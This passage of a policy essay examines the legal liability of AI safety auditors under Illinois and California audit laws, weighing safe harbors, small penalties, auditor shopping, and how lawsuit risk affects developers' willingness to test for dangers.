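People whom a model physically harms are a more serious worry. Accountants seldom face such claims, because false accounts rarely injure anyone, but safety testers do. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a man hurt by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved the design. The court relied on section 324A of the *Restatement*, which covers someone who takes on work for one party that he should recognize as necessary to protect others. If he does it carelessly, he can be liable for physical harm in any of these cases:

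- his carelessness increased the risk
- he took over a duty that his client owed to the victim
- the client or the victim relied on his work

A victim therefore doesn't need to have read the audit. A disclaimer addressed to readers may not protect the auditor much against a victim who never read it.

The victim must show that a careful audit would have prevented the harm. That would be difficult with an Illinois audit, which is annual, mostly covers what the developer has already done, and gives the auditor no power to stop a release. It would be easier if the developer had waited for an evaluator's approval before releasing the model. So the embedded evaluators that California is considering could do more good than annual auditors but also be more exposed to liability.

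Under Illinois law, a defendant with less than 25 percent of the fault generally owes only its own share of damages other than medical expenses. If a model caused $1 billion of property damage and the jury put 2 percent of the blame on the auditor, the auditor would owe $20 million. A big accounting firm could pay that, but most evaluators probably couldn't.

Finally, a developer might sue over a report that makes it look bad. Bose sued Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, for product disparagement after the magazine criticized a Bose loudspeaker in 1970. The Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union in 1984 because it had not published a knowing or reckless falsehood. An AI evaluator would have a good defence too, especially in Illinois, where the developer publishes the report itself, but it might also have to wait years to win. A claim that the evaluator had revealed confidential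 information would probably be more dangerous, because the truth of the information would be no defence.

The insurer, the bank and the injured residents would sue the auditor over a report that was too favorable, while the developer would sue over one that was too harsh. The developer can also hire a different auditor next year, which costs it much less than a lawsuit.

### Protecting auditors without leaving a gap

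*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Only auditors that follow established best practices would qualify, and the protection would have to avoid what the paper calls a liability gap.

The case for protecting auditors is easiest to make for a firm with little capital. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor has $5 million and makes $200,000 on each audit. It puts the chance of a ruinous lawsuit at 0.1 percent for a modest model and 5 percent for the most capable one on the market. Its expected loss is $5,000 on the first audit and $250,000 on the second, so it audits the modest model and declines the most capable one, which is the riskiest and most needs an independent check.

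A higher fee would solve this in theory. An extra $100,000 would make the second job worthwhile, and a developer with revenue above $500 million could easily afford it. But there may be a limit to what developers will pay, because if no audit takes place, the fine in Illinois is at most $1 million for a first violation. The fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay an auditor much more than that. The developer also has a reputation to protect, which may be a stronger reason to pay.

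As with greenhouse-gas verifiers, a poorer firm that didn't mind going bankrupt might still take the second job. The riskiest models would then go to the auditors least able to pay damages for their mistakes.

A conditional safe harbor would protect an auditor from liability for an honest mistake only if it had followed the accepted procedures. After a disaster, however, the developer could also try to escape liability by arguing that it had reasonably relied on a respected auditor's favorable report. If a court accepted that argument and the auditor had immunity, the victims would have nobody to sue.

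SB 813 already deals with half of this problem, because an audit isn't conclusive and the developer can still lose in court. California could therefore protect auditors from liability with little loss to victims, provided the developer could pay. If the developer were insolvent, victims would lose their claim against the auditor when they most needed it, though that claim might not be worth much if the auditor had only $5 million.

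The bigger difficulty is that a safe harbor for auditors that follow best practices requires established best practices. If the standards are vague, an auditor will have to argue in court about whether it met them, which is the expense it wanted to avoid. A precise checklist would give it little reason to look at anything not on the list. Brundage and colleagues also want a program to accredit auditors and a body like the PCAOB to oversee them, and a safe harbor would work much better once those existed.

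Some of their other proposals would protect auditors by making reports clearer. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody can do that yet. If a report stated its level, readers would know how much the auditor had taken on trust, as they do with limited assurance for emissions. They also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. An auditor that had approved a model in July would then not appear to be vouching for the November version.

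Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from a safe harbor. Others have no such interest, such as Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has argued for making AI developers strictly liable. However, the paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### Penalties too small to matter

Other critics think auditors have too little to fear. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competing auditors will do the minimum the government requires and try to be quick and cheap. He mainly criticizes a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom to give developers certified by a licensed IVO partial protection from lawsuits. SB 813 as passed gives developers considerably less protection.

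Scholl gives the example of the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, who paid a fine of just $745,000. If a firm could make an extra $500,000 by being careless, a fine of that size would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above 67 percent. (The $500,000 is invented.)

He also points to the credit rating agencies before 2008. A bank that disliked one agency's view of its mortgage bonds could go to another. An agency that refused to change its view would have lost market share at once, while any penalty was years away and would never be large enough to threaten the firm. The later settlements support him. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, and both are still in business. Arthur Andersen's clients did abandon it, but Scholl thinks governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting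 firm because so few are left.

This conflicts less with the argument for a safe harbor than it seems to. Fines are small and fairly predictable, while a lawsuit after a disaster is unlikely but could be enormous. A large firm can ignore the fines and survive the lawsuit, so neither may make it very careful. A small evaluator might also ignore the fines but refuse a job because of the risk of a lawsuit. A safe harbor would make the small evaluator more willing to work, but it would also remove one of the few reasons the large firm has to be careful.

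Changing how auditors get work might do more than changing their liability. Illinois forbids a developer to make payment depend on the audit's results, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Scholl considers assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from shopping around, but objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That objection is fair for a market in which auditors compete on quality, but if Scholl is right that they would compete on speed and price, random assignment would lose little.

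### When the developer would rather not know

Liability also affects what developers let auditors find. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers but warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks. This is a serious drawback because the public depends heavily on developers to discover them.

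Suppose a developer suspects that its model could help someone attack a power grid. If it commissions a test and the suspicion is right, it has a document showing that it knew of the danger. If an attack follows, the plaintiffs will show that document to a jury. If the developer never runs the test, it can say that nobody could have foreseen the attack. A court might consider the failure to test careless in itself, but carelessness is harder to prove than knowledge.

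A voluntary audit creates the same sort of document, so some developers may not want one. SB 813 slightly reduces this reluctance by letting a developer benefit from an audit in court. Illinois goes further by requiring the audit. The developer must also keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the document will exist if anyone sues.

Even in a compulsory audit, the auditor can't examine the results of tests that the developer never ran. An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, and can report that the developer's framework called for the missing tests. A developer might respond by writing a framework that promises less, and its auditor could then truthfully report that the developer had complied. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and wants government institutions or neutral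 outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers are investigating the risks properly. That is closer to judging whether protocols are adequate, as under the FRONTIER Act, than to checking whether a developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois.

One of his proposals might incidentally help auditors. He would let a victim's case against the developer reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong had a person done it. Victims would then have less need for the auditor's papers and less reason to sue the auditor as well.

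### What makes evaluators cautious now

Evaluators already have a more immediate worry than lawsuits, which is losing access to the companies they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's audit laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also reports complaints about conflicts of interest and tests that companies run mainly for show. Nobody quoted in the article mentions a fear of being sued. This is weak evidence that lawsuits worry them less, since the article isn't about liability, but they had the chance to bring it up.

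An evaluator afraid of lawsuits would turn down work, charge more or add caveats, while one afraid of losing access would take the work and soften its criticism. Bauer-Kahan was describing the second kind of caution, which a safe harbor from lawsuits by strangers would not reduce. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators addressed it more directly in a September 2026 letter, asking developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pool the money that pays evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed.

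It is hard to tell whether liability explains an auditor's caveats. METR states the limits of its reviews prominently, which would help it in court, but a careful scientist with no knowledge of section 552 would do the same. The case for liability as the cause would be stronger if the caveats grew longer when the legal risk rose and the research stayed the same.

The Malackowskis think accounting firms know how to audit a company against written controls and can hire the technical talent they lack, but will struggle to fit expertise in AI models into auditing methods that satisfy the Illinois standard. They say specialist laboratories understand the models but test them rather than certify compliance, and that many have research relationships with the developers. They claim the Act forbids these relationships, which overstates what it says. The Act bars an auditor if either party has a "financial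 interest" in the other, and a shared research project isn't obviously one. The Malackowskis also sell AI assurance, so they gain if both groups of competitors look unsuitable.

None of these obstacles is a fear of liability, and some firms are entering the field anyway. Anthropic lists Accenture among its evaluators, and the Malackowskis founded their company to do this work. Insurance exclusions could make liability a deterrent. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests. If an exclusion covered an auditor's professional insurance, the auditor would have to pay for a lawsuit itself, and a small one might reasonably stop taking risky clients.

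The first Illinois audits, in 2028, should make it easier to tell whether evaluators refuse work because of liability, limited access or a shortage of staff. If an evaluator refuses to audit a developer that has offered a good fee and full access, then agrees once the developer promises to cover its legal losses, liability was almost certainly the reason. If it agrees once it gets two more months or permission to take notes, the problem was access. If it refuses every developer, including those with modest models, it may just be short of staff. Fees will help too, if anyone publishes them. An auditor that charges extra for the most capable models, beyond the additional hours they take, is probably charging for risk.
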